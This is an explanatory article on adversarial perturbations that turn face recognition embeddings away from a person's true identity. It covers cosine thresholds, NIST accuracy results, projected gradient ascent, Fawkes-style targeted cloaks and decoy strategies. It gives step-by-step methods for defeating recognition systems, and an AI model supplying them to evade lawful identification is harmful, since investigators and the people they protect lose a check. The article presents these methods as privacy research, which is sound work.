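# Adversarial perturbations that make face embeddings inaccurate

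## How face recognition networks match people, and where a perturbation can enter

Current face recognition systems use a neural network to turn a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two photos as showing the same person when their embeddings are close together. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a photo, computed to make the network's output wrong while the photo looks much the same to people. It can move a photo's embedding so far that the photo no longer matches others of the same person. Researchers first studied this as a security flaw. Some now study it as a way for people to protect themselves, because companies and governments search collections of millions of faces, often without the consent of the people in them.

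### From photo to match

A recognition system first uses a detector to find the face in a photo. An alignment step rotates and scales that part of the photo so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in roughly standard positions, and the system then crops and resizes the result. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), which describes a tool that perturbs photos before people post them, uses crops of 112 by 112 pixels. The embedding network converts the crop into an embedding, usually 128 or 512 numbers, which engineers also call a template or a feature vector.

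Whoever runs the system, the operator, has already put a set of photos with known identities through the same steps and stored the embeddings in a gallery, along with names, links or other notes. The probe is the new photo, whose subject the operator wants to identify. The system compares the probe's embedding with those in the gallery and returns the nearest. Very little of this requires special resources. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2021) describes a company that downloads a public network, scrapes photos from social media and releases an app. When someone photographs a stranger with the app, the company's server sends back the most similar faces with their profiles.

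The people in the gallery need not appear in the network's training data. Some earlier deep networks could only identify people on a fixed list. Current ones learn an embedding space in which photos of the same person lie close together and far from photos of anyone else. Many are trained with a margin loss, such as ArcFace or CosFace (a loss is the number that training minimizes). During training, the network has an extra final layer that holds one direction in the embedding space for each person in the training set. The loss stays high unless a photo's embedding is closer to the correct person's direction than to any other by some margin, so training pulls each person's photos into a tighter cluster and pushes the clusters apart. ArcFace adds a fixed margin to the angle between the embedding and the correct direction, while CosFace subtracts one from the cosine of that angle. Cherepanova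 and colleagues trained their networks this way on more than five million photos of over 85,000 people. After training, engineers discard the extra layer and keep the part that computes embeddings, which also works for people outside the training set.

### Scores, thresholds and ranks

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

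cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Evtimov and colleagues instead scale both embeddings to length 1 and take the squared distance between them. That distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), so both measures rank the gallery in the same order.

Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers. The probe is (1, 0), Alice's gallery photo is (0.8, 0.6) and Bob's is (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for Alice, and 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28 for Bob. The search returns Alice. (Two dimensions are cramped. Alice's and Bob's gallery photos also score 0.8 against each other, which a good network with 512 numbers would very rarely give to two strangers.)

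Systems use these scores for verification and identification. Verification compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. Identification compares one probe with a whole gallery to determine who the person is, and is the main concern for someone who wants to avoid being recognised. It can be done with or without a match threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. At a threshold of 0.5, Alice's score of 0.8 is a match and Bob's 0.28 is not, but at 0.9 neither is a match and the system reports nobody.

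The operator chooses the threshold, and raising it lowers false positives but increases misses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines both error rates. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone. Some developers score similarity from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and none of these scores is a probability, so a user who measures a drop in similarity on one network can't tell what the same drop would mean on another.

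Automated uses such as aircraft boarding need a threshold, because no person checks each result. An investigator can instead look through the closest candidates by eye, without a threshold. Rank-k accuracy is the share of such searches in which the right person appears among the k closest gallery photos. Cherepanova and colleagues argue that rank-50 accuracy is a more realistic test of protection than rank-1, since police departments often compile a list of suspects. The protection rate counts the opposite outcome, as the share of searches in which the system fails to identify the protected person.

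A perturbation can push a person's match score below a threshold without changing their place in a ranked search. For example, if it moves the embedding of Alice's gallery photo from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), her score against the probe falls to 0.6. A system with a threshold of 0.7 now reports no match. A ranked search still puts Alice first, and will do so until her score falls below Bob's 0.28.

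### How accurate the best systems are

On photos that nobody has manipulated, the leading systems make very few mistakes. In NIST's results of July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of one search in a thousand, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). For ranked search there is a figure from August 2025. An algorithm from the US company ROC searched a gallery of 1.6 million faces with photos from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks, and it failed to put the right person first about one time in a thousand. (That takes the number in Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithms consistent performance in NIST tests* as a fraction, the form in which NIST publishes its rates.)

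Results from 2026 point to further gains, though most published accounts focus on rankings. In August the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities, and that its errors in matching visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims, and it gave no absolute error rate. The same month, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between leading algorithms were narrowing. By September TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had climbed high on the identification leaderboard (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). A user therefore can't assume that only one or two companies have a strong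 recogniser.

Much of the improvement came before these results. NIST found in 2018 that at least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013. Evtimov and colleagues cite error rates under 0.2% from the 2018 tests, in a gallery of 12 million identities. The 2018 and 2024 figures come from different tests, so the small difference between them does not mean that progress stopped.

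In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes putting a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with other photos of himself, using ten algorithms. The photos that returned him first, with a high score, included one with his head turned 90 degrees, one with it tilted 55 degrees and one with a shadow on his face. In an earlier round, algorithms from about 2023 had also found him when he wore sunglasses. A few photos were harder to match. One search did not return him among the first 50 candidates, and for another photo only one algorithm found him, at rank 15.

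According to Grother, the remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long ageing, children's faces and injuries. Systems also sometimes match the wrong person, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed such a misidentification, as of March 2026. Averages also hide differences between demographic groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that these differences persist in the latest verification results. In one example from NIST, an algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, although part of such a gap reflects how many people from each group were in the gallery.

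Grother says a face search will succeed every time if it uses a leading recent algorithm, the gallery contains a photo of the person that is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. NIST's accuracy figures are therefore the baseline that a perturbation has to overcome, and they don't measure how well the same systems withstand one.

### Adversarial examples

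A good face recognition system can still match a face after the head turns 90 degrees, even though almost every pixel changes. In an adversarial example, a small change to the pixels causes a large change in the embedding. A program computes this small change by repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that moves the embedding most. Random noise of the same size usually changes the embedding far less.

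The perturbation budget limits how much the photo may change. Its most common form is a cap ε on the change to each pixel value: |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε, where *x* is the original photo, *x*′ is the perturbed one and *i* runs over the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. A larger budget allows a larger embedding error, the distance between the embeddings of the perturbed and original photos, but it also makes the change easier to see. LowKey has no fixed cap and instead maximises the embedding error minus a penalty for visible difference.

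An untargeted perturbation, such as those LowKey computes, pushes a photo's embedding away from the true one, towards no particular point. A targeted perturbation pulls the embedding towards a chosen point, such as the embedding of Bob's photo at (0.28, 0.96). If it moved the embedding of Alice's gallery photo to that point, her score against the probe would drop from 0.8 to 0.28. Either kind can be used for dodging, which means making a photo fail to match other photos of the same person. Impersonation, which means making a photo match somebody else, needs a target.

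The user needs the operator's network to compute the perturbation exactly. Evtimov and colleagues note that the user could get it if the operator uses a public network, the network leaks, or a regulator forces its release. Otherwise, the user computes the perturbation on a surrogate network that is open to inspection and relies on transfer, which means that the perturbation also works on a network it was not computed on. Most commercial systems use networks that users cannot inspect, so most users' protection depends on transfer.

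### Who controls each point of entry

A perturbation can enter through photos that end up in the gallery, through the probe photo, or on the face itself in front of a camera. In each case, it has to pass through detection, alignment and resizing before it reaches the network, so LowKey includes these steps when it computes a perturbation.

Users control the photos they upload, which are part of what a scraper will add to a **gallery**, but not the photos that friends or employers post, that the police or a visa office takes, or that a company copied years ago. Those clean, or unperturbed, photos matter because the search finds the nearest photo. If the gallery holds Alice's original photo and ten perturbed ones, the original still scores 0.8 and the search still returns her. Cherepanova and colleagues perturbed every gallery photo of the 100 people they protected, so their results describe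 users who have no clean photos in the gallery. Evtimov and colleagues assume that the operator already has some. They have other people upload decoys, which are photos perturbed so that their embeddings land near the protected person's, to try to crowd the clean photos out of the results. Users mostly cannot get perturbed photos into official galleries, although Grother points out that some passport applications accept photos that applicants supply, which he treats as an opening for fraud.

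The searcher normally supplies the **probe**. It may come from a surveillance camera or a stranger's phone, and Evtimov and colleagues assume that users have no control over it. However, if the searcher submits a copy of a photo that the user posted, for example on an anonymous profile, the copy carries the perturbation. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so moving the probe away from a clean gallery photo works as well as moving the gallery photo away from a clean probe. Old clean photos in the gallery do not by themselves defeat the protection in this case, because the perturbation only has to move the probe away from all of them.

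Users control what they wear, and researchers have built glasses frames and hats with adversarial patterns. A digital perturbation can set each pixel to an exact value, but a printed pattern has to keep working as the camera, light, distance and head angle vary. The operator controls the camera, and neither side fully controls the other conditions. Cherepanova and colleagues note that such patterns do not work consistently across environments, and Evtimov and colleagues add that people may not want to dress this way every day. But what they wear is the only point of entry users control when their clean photos are already in the gallery and somebody else owns the camera.

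## Theory: how to make an embedding as wrong as possible

A user who perturbs a photo before posting it doesn't know which probe an operator will later compare it with. But a good network places clean photos of the same person close together, so a future probe will probably land near the embedding that the photo had before the change. Evtimov and colleagues therefore move each photo away from itself. For an original photo *x*, they look for the photo *z* that solves

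maximise D(*x*, *z*) subject to ‖*x* − *z*‖∞ ≤ ε

D is again the squared distance between embeddings of length 1, and so the square of the embedding error. The constraint caps the largest change to any pixel value, ‖*x* − *z*‖∞, at the usual ε. The user can set up this problem with a photo, a network and a value for ε, without other photos of herself or knowledge of who else is in the gallery.

The scaling matters because operators compare the directions of embeddings. A perturbation could double the length of the network's raw output without changing its direction. The new raw output would be far from the original, but every cosine similarity would stay the same, so the search would still return her.

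### Why the search cannot start at the original photo

The usual way to solve such a problem is to follow the gradient, which lists how fast D rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in network training, can also compute this one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single step along the signs of a gradient can fool many image classifiers (networks that assign each photo to a category on a fixed list). Here, the same step from the original photo changes nothing.

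To see why, write *z* = *x* + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and let *f* be the network including the scaling to length 1. Then

D = ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖²

∇D = 2 *J*(*x* + δ)ᵀ (*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*))

*J* is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each pixel value, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. At δ = 0 the last bracket is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*), which is zero, so the whole gradient is zero for any network. D is also zero there and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum at the original photo. For example, a toy network with one pixel and *f*(*x*) = 3*x* has D = 9δ². Its slope is 18δ, which is zero at δ = 0 but 0.018 at δ = 0.001.

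Evtimov and colleagues report that a search starting at *x* gets stuck, so they first add a little random noise, drawn from a normal distribution cut off at −ε and ε. This random start is necessary when the search maximizes the distance from the original photo's embedding, because that distance is flat at *x*. The amount of noise hardly matters for escaping the flat point, since any noise that changes the embedding gives the gradient a direction. For classifiers, a random start is an optional refinement, because the loss they use normally has a slope at the original photo. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes software in which users can switch off the random start.

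Researchers had already met this obstacle when training classifiers. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) wanted classifiers whose output stays stable under small changes to the input. They compared the outputs before and after a change, and found that the gradient of this comparison is always zero when the change is zero. In *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings*, Kreyssig and Woodland (2020) applied the same derivation to networks that recognise people by voice. Their case is very close to face recognition, since they also maximise an angular distance between an embedding and its perturbed version. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) applies the derivation to radio signals.

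### Which directions move the embedding most

Near the original photo, the network is almost linear, so *f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *J*δ. Substituting this into D gives

D ≈ ‖*J*δ‖² = δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses this kind of approximation because adversarial perturbations are usually very small. While the approximation holds, doubling the perturbation doubles the embedding error and quadruples D.

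The formula also explains why random noise does so little. A crop of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels has 37,632 pixel values, and the embedding has 512 numbers, so *J* has 512 rows and 37,632 columns. At least 37,120 independent directions therefore leave the embedding unchanged, to a first approximation. For a perturbation of fixed overall length, the best direction is the eigenvector of *J*ᵀ*J* with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. A perturbation in the best direction raises D in proportion to the largest eigenvalue, while a random one of the same length raises D on average in proportion to the mean of all 37,632 eigenvalues. At most 512 of those are above zero, so the best direction raises D at least 37,632 / 512 = 73.5 times as much as a random one does on average.

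That is only a lower bound, and a trained network's sensitivity can vary far more with direction. In Kreyssig and Woodland's speech network, one gradient step from a random start produced a cosine distance up to 10,000 times that from the random noise alone. Their cosine distance is a quarter of D, so the embedding error was up to 100 times larger.

One step can achieve so much because the gradient near *x* is approximately 2*J*ᵀ*J*δ, so computing it multiplies the noise δ by *J*ᵀ*J*. Suppose that this matrix stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, and that the noise has components of 0.1 and 1 along them. After one multiplication the components are 10 and 1, so the noise already points mostly along the sensitive direction. After another they are 1,000 and 1. This repeated multiplication is called power iteration. Miyato and colleagues and Kreyssig and Woodland found that a single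 round was enough for their purposes.

The approximation has the same value for δ and −δ, so the best direction always comes as a pair of opposites, and the random noise determines which one the search follows. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) advises choosing the sign carefully, and it tries both and keeps the one with the larger effect. For a user, the two signs can differ in a way that D does not measure, as Alice's case shows below.

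### Projected gradient ascent, step by step

The approximation holds only near the original photo, but a user wants to turn the embedding by a large angle, so she takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent (PGD) because they flip the sign of the objective. Evtimov and colleagues took the method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Applied to the embedding error, it runs as follows.

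1. Compute the embedding of the original photo and store it. It stays fixed throughout.
2. Add random noise of at most ε to each pixel value.
3. Run the current photo through the network and compute D.
4. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of D with respect to each pixel value.
5. Raise each pixel value by a small step α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
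6. Return any pixel value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values below 0 or above 255. This is the projection.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until D stops rising or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel starts at 120 and the noise moves it to 123. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value goes to 125, 127 and then 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient at that pixel later turns negative, the value can come down again.

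Step 5 uses only the sign of each slope because the cap applies to each pixel value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how far another can change, so a value with a shallow slope can also change by the full step. In the approximation δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ, at least one of the best perturbations changes every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε. There are 2 to the power of 37,632 such combinations, far too many to try, so the user follows slopes instead.

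Evtimov and colleagues compute their decoys with the targeted form of the same method. They allow up to 400 rounds and stop early after ten without improvement, but they use 2,000 rounds when the decoys have to work on a network they can't inspect. As in LowKey, *f* has to include any cropping and resizing that the operator's system does first.

None of this guarantees the largest possible error. The search ends at a local maximum, a point from which no small step increases the error, and a higher one may exist elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is on classifiers for handwritten digits and for small photos of objects, restarting the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few rounds, and the final values lay close together with no extreme outliers. The maxima were quite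 different, with angles near 90 degrees between the perturbations.

If the embedding error behaves like their classification loss, a few random starts should do about as well as many, and each start will give a different perturbation. It is plausible that embeddings behave this way, but their experiment does not show it. They also note that much better maxima could exist that gradients are unlikely to find, so the error that a search reaches is a lower bound on how wrong the embedding can become.

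### Why small changes are enough

Changes that people barely notice can turn an embedding by more than 90 degrees. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many tiny effects add up, so the network doesn't need a major flaw for this to happen.

Each output of a purely linear network is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A perturbation δ changes one output by the sum of the products *w*ᵢδᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight on pixel value *i*. The user can make every product positive by raising pixel values that have positive weights and lowering those that have negative weights. If the user changes each of the *n* pixel values by ε, and the weights have an average absolute value of *m*, the output increases by ε*mn*.

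For a face crop, *n* is 37,632. Suppose that every weight has size 0.001 and that ε is 8/255 ≈ 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The aligned change moves the output by 37,632 × 0.001 × 0.031 ≈ 1.18. If each pixel value instead moves by the same amount with a random sign, most of the products cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of *n*, which is about 194, so the output moves by about 194 × 0.001 × 0.031 ≈ 0.006. A typical entry in an embedding of length 1 with 512 numbers is about 0.044, so the aligned change would be about 27 times as large as a typical entry, and the random change about a seventh as large.

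This illustration is linear, and the weight of 0.001 is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. It also overstates how far a user can move the embedding. An embedding has 512 outputs, each with its own pattern of signs, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually can't align with several sets of weights at once. The best direction of *J*ᵀ*J* is the compromise between them.

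Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the idea on a model that is linear up to its last step, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large cap, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. With the same cap, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits after a single step. A step computed from a linear approximation would not work so well if the network were strongly curved over that distance.

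Researchers still disagree about how much the linear account explains. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents the large number of inputs as a potential cause of adversarial vulnerability in linear classifiers. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists the linear account as one of three kinds of explanation and finds no consensus. Mądry and colleagues found direct evidence that the account is incomplete: some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match with that gradient became worse as the perturbations grew. The linear sum is therefore a poor guide to which large perturbation is best, although it explains well why small changes can have large effects. Projected gradient ascent does not rely on the linear account being complete, because it recalculates the gradient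 in every round.

### How far the embedding has to turn

As before, D = 2 − 2 cos θ, but θ is now the angle between the original embedding and the perturbed one. D is 2 when the two are at a right angle and reaches its maximum of 4 when they are opposite. Its slope with respect to θ is 2 sin θ, which is greatest at 90 degrees and zero at the start, where θ = 0. The zero slope at the start is another form of the zero-gradient problem.

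A right angle to the original embedding may not be the best place to stop, because the operator compares the perturbed photo with a probe, which is a different photo. At a right angle, the perturbed photo has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original, about what two random directions in a 512-dimensional space would have, but its similarity with the probe can still be above 0.

In the example from the previous section, the probe was (1, 0), Alice's gallery photo was (0.8, 0.6) and Bob's was (0.28, 0.96). Rotating Alice's embedding by 90 degrees in either direction makes D exactly 2, but the two directions affect the match differently. Rotating it counterclockwise gives (−0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with the probe is −0.6, so the match fails. Rotating it clockwise moves it past the probe to (0.6, −0.8), whose cosine with the probe is 0.6. A system with a threshold of 0.5 still reports a match,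 and a ranked search still puts Alice ahead of Bob, who scores 0.28.

Alice doesn't know where the probe will be, so she can't choose the safe side, but she can turn the embedding far enough that the side doesn't matter. Angles obey a triangle inequality, so the angle between the probe and the perturbed photo is at least the angle of the turn minus the angle between the probe and the original photo. Alice's clean score of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36.9 degrees. If the threshold is 0.4, any angle above 66.4 degrees is a miss. A turn of more than 36.9 + 66.4 ≈ 103 degrees, or a D of about 2.46, therefore rules out a match whichever direction the embedding turns. She needs a turn of about 111 degrees to be sure of falling behind Bob in a ranked search.

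In general, the turn must exceed arccos(*s*) + arccos(*t*), where *s* is the score the clean photo would have had against the probe and *t* is the threshold.

| Clean score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97° | 103° | 109° |
| 0.7 | 106° | 112° | 118° |
| 0.6 | 113° | 120° | 126° |

A lower threshold requires a larger turn. A lower clean score does too, because a probe that resembles the original photo less can lie further from it in any direction, including the direction in which the perturbation moves the embedding.

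These angles are for the worst case, which is less common than a two-dimensional picture suggests. An embedding of 512 numbers can turn in many directions, and few of them lead towards the probe. If the direction of the turn is unrelated to the probe's position, a turn of 90 degrees brings Alice's score to within a few hundredths of 0, and a turn of about 60 degrees lowers it to around 0.4. But the search favours directions to which the network is sensitive, and ordinary photos of Alice may also differ from one another in some of those directions. Alice can't check this for a probe that nobody has taken yet.

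This is why users maximise the error instead of stopping at a right angle. Every degree beyond 90 protects against more of the possible probes without raising the cap on each pixel value. The extra rotation also leaves a margin for when the operator's network differs from the user's and reproduces only part of the shift.

### Steering towards another person

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start from the same ideal and then depart from it. Fawkes is a tool that cloaks photos before people post them. Its ideal cloak maximises the distance between the embeddings of the clean and the cloaked photo, within a budget for visible change. The actual program solves a different problem. It takes a photo *x*_T of a dissimilar person and minimises the distance between that photo's embedding and the cloaked one:

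minimise ‖*f*(*x*_T) − *f*(*x* + δ)‖ subject to a limit on visible change

Shan and colleagues give two reasons for using a target. It speeds up the search through the complicated space of embeddings, and it keeps the program from producing extreme embeddings, which an operator could find with anomaly detection (software that flags unusual data).

The formulas above show one way a target helps the search. If the program minimises the squared distance, the gradient at the original photo is 2*J*ᵀ(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_T)). The term in brackets is the difference between two people's embeddings, which is not zero, so the search can normally start at the original photo without added noise. It also doesn't have to choose between two opposite directions.

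Fawkes chooses one target for all of a user's photos. It draws random candidates from a public collection and averages the embeddings of each candidate's photos. It then measures the distance from each average to the nearest of the user's photos and picks the candidate for whom this distance is largest. If Alice has two photos, at distances of 1.3 and 0.6 from one candidate and 0.9 and 0.8 from another, Fawkes picks the second because 0.8 is more than 0.6. This rule avoids candidates who are very different from Alice in one of her photos but rather similar in another.

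The program then pairs each of Alice's photos with a random photo of the target and computes a separate cloak for each pair. It has no cap on individual pixel values. Instead it measures visible change with DSSIM, an index that compares the structure of two images and follows human judgement more closely than a pixel cap does, and it uses a budget ρ of 0.007. The quantity it minimises is

‖*f*(*x*_T) − *f*(*x* + δ)‖ + λ · max(DSSIM − ρ, 0)

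The second term is zero while the change stays within the budget and grows once the change exceeds it, and λ sets how steeply it grows. The program expresses pixel values through the tanh function, which keeps them in the valid range without a projection. It then runs 1,000 rounds of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. Every photo gets its own cloak, so an operator can't learn one pattern and subtract it from all of them.

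Shan and colleagues assumed a somewhat different operator, who uses the scraped photos to train a classifier on top of an existing embedding network. In their account, the classifier learns to associate Alice's name with the region around the target and assigns her clean photos to whoever else is near her true position. The argument holds even if the target person is not in the operator's collection, as long as the collection includes someone else who is closer to Alice's true position than her cloaked photos are.

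If targeted search moves the embedding of Alice's gallery photo exactly onto that of a stranger's photo, any probe of Alice gets the same score against her gallery photo as against the stranger's. A good network keeps such scores low, so Alice doesn't need the 103-degree turn that the angle rule requires. She probably couldn't get one this way, because if unrelated faces are close to right angles apart, a real person's embedding is unlikely to be that far from hers. The assurance of a low score weakens if the search doesn't reach the target. In the example, Bob's photo is 36.9 degrees from Alice's. A perturbation that covers half of that angle leaves her with a score of 0.57 against the probe, compared with 0.28 if it had covered the full angle.

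Untargeted search doesn't have to reach a particular embedding, so it can use whichever directions the network is most sensitive to. Shan and colleagues name its weakness, which is that the point opposite Alice's embedding may be somewhere no real face ever lands. An operator who looks for such outliers could remove the photo or take it as a sign that someone is trying to hide. Choosing a target means giving up the larger error, which a user has little reason to do unless they expect the operator to inspect the gallery.

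### Earlier work on distorting features

Both approaches grew out of research on networks that recognise objects. Until the mid-2010s, most work on adversarial examples tried to make a network mislabel a picture. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) targeted the layers inside the network instead. They searched for a small change to a source image that brought its internal representation as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image, and called the results feature adversaries. Fawkes solves the same problem for faces, but measures visible change differently.

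With a cap of 10 out of 255, they could make almost any image's internal representation resemble that of almost any other, while people saw only the source. With a cap of 5, the search still cut the distance to the guide by at least a fifth in 99.9% of more than 20,000 pairs. They also tested whether the new representations were unnatural. Across six networks, with 100 pairs each, between 71% and 91% of the perturbed images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guide. In two further tests, the perturbed images were as typical of the region around the guide as other images there. These results support the second reason that Shan and colleagues give for using a target, although the networks classified objects and scenes and the evidence predates current face recognition.

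The untargeted version followed two years later. In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) proposed maximising the distance between a network's internal features for the original and the perturbed image, which they call neural representation distortion. Their algorithm is nearly the same as the one above, except that each step is as large as the whole budget. It adds random noise in the first round, then takes sign steps and clips the result to within ε of the original. They started with noise because a more deliberate change, such as a particular image transformation, might bias the result. Earlier methods either computed one pattern for all images or needed the correct label for each. This method perturbs each image separately without needing its label, so it suits embedding networks that have no list of labels.

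They maximised the distortion so that the perturbation would transfer to other networks. They had noticed that running a common iterative method for longer against one network's labels produced smaller and smaller changes in the features, and that a second network then recovered some of its accuracy. A perturbation can be finely tuned to one network's decision and hardly disturb the features that other networks also rely on. In *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) later found in tests on object classifiers that the size of the change in the features correlates with success on unseen networks.

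Naseer and colleagues computed their perturbations on a middle layer of VGG-16, an older object-recognition network, because they could not get enough distortion from two newer designs, Inception and ResNet, within the budget. The maximum error depends on the network as well as on ε, so the choice of surrogate network can determine how much a user gains from maximising it.

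## Experiments where the network is known

When the user has the operator's own network, perturbations lose no effectiveness by transferring to a different one, so these experiments show them under the best conditions. In the simplest experiment, Evtimov and colleagues drew 19 people at random from the test part of VGGFace2, a large research collection of web photos, and put 50 photos of each into a gallery of 950. Five more photos of each person served as probes. The user and the operator used the same Inception-ResNet network, trained on the other part of the collection. Evtimov and colleagues perturbed all of a person's gallery photos with the untargeted search and left the probes unchanged.

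They measured the results in two ways. Recall at k is the share of the k nearest gallery photos that show the right person:

recall at k = (the person's photos among the k nearest) / k

The discovery rate at k, also called rank-k accuracy, is the share of searches in which at least one of the k nearest photos shows the right person. If a search for Alice returns ten photos and three are of her, recall is 30% and the search counts as a discovery. Recall matters most if the operator skims the results and picks the name that comes up most often, while the discovery rate matters most if an investigator follows up every candidate.

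With a budget of 0.04, recall fell almost to zero and the discovery rate at k = 100 fell to about 10%. This budget applies to photos whose pixel values are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the original values have a standard deviation of 60 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value can change by at most 2.4.

A discovery rate of 10% is far below what chance would give. The 100 nearest photos are more than a tenth of this gallery, so if Alice's 50 photos were ranked at random, at least one would be among the nearest 100 in more than 99% of searches. The perturbation therefore pushed her photos behind those of strangers, as one would expect if it turned their embeddings well past a right angle. The sample is small, with only 95 searches (five probes for each of 19 people). Evtimov and colleagues also ran some experiments on the full dataset and found no substantial differences.

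### Clean photos left in the gallery

This result holds only if the user perturbs every photo. When Evtimov and colleagues let users perturb only 75% of their photos, leaving about 12 of the 50 clean, the discovery rate rose drastically.

One clean photo in the gallery can be enough to defeat cloaking. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people, they cloaked the person's gallery photos, about 66 on average, with Fawkes or LowKey and searched with clean photos of the same person. Leaving one gallery photo clean reduced the protection rate so much that they consider both tools broken in that situation.

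Photos with an outdated cloak can weaken a user's protection as much as uncloaked photos. The April 2021 version of Fawkes computes its cloaks on a network called Celeb1M. When an operator used that network and all of a user's photos had the new cloak, every search failed. When half of the photos instead had the original 2020 cloak, which doesn't work on Celeb1M, only 6% of searches failed.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that an operator can avoid cloaks by collecting only photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out. This works for years, because a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. Even a perfect perturbation would therefore come too late for most people with a long public history online. The argument does not apply to people who had no public photos at that time, and it will weaken as the old photos age, since Grother lists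 long ageing among the remaining causes of error.

### Decoys from other people

Evtimov and colleagues try to crowd old clean photos out of the results with decoys, which are perturbed photos of other people, called protectors. To test this, they perturbed each of the 950 photos 18 times, once towards each of the other people, and mixed the resulting decoys with clean photos. They also compared four places protectors could aim for.

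| Where the decoys aim | Result |
|---|---|
| The same photo of Alice for every decoy | A clean photo of Alice still came first in 80–90% of searches, even with large budgets |
| A random photo of Alice for each decoy | With budgets of 0.04 or more, a clean photo of Alice came first in about 20% of searches, but at least one was always among the first 100 |
| The average of Alice's embeddings | Recall was 10–20% higher than with random photos, but fewer searches found her at k = 100 |
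| Random points spread around that average | About as good as the average, or worse |

The embedding of one photo of Alice is a poor predictor of the next probe's embedding. The average embedding of her photos is a better predictor, so decoys aimed at it take up many of the places in a long list of results. Some of Alice's clean photos will still be closer to a given probe than the decoys are, so the decoys work less well in short lists. The best perturbation budget was 0.06, and larger ones helped only marginally.

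Recall at k = 50 fell fastest with the number of decoys when they aimed at the average. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that protectors who know the network need to supply two to four decoys for each clean photo. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that it takes at least five to bring recall at k = 1 below 50%, without specifying whether the protectors know the network. (On Microsoft's Azure service, whose network they could not inspect, the strongest result took 36.)

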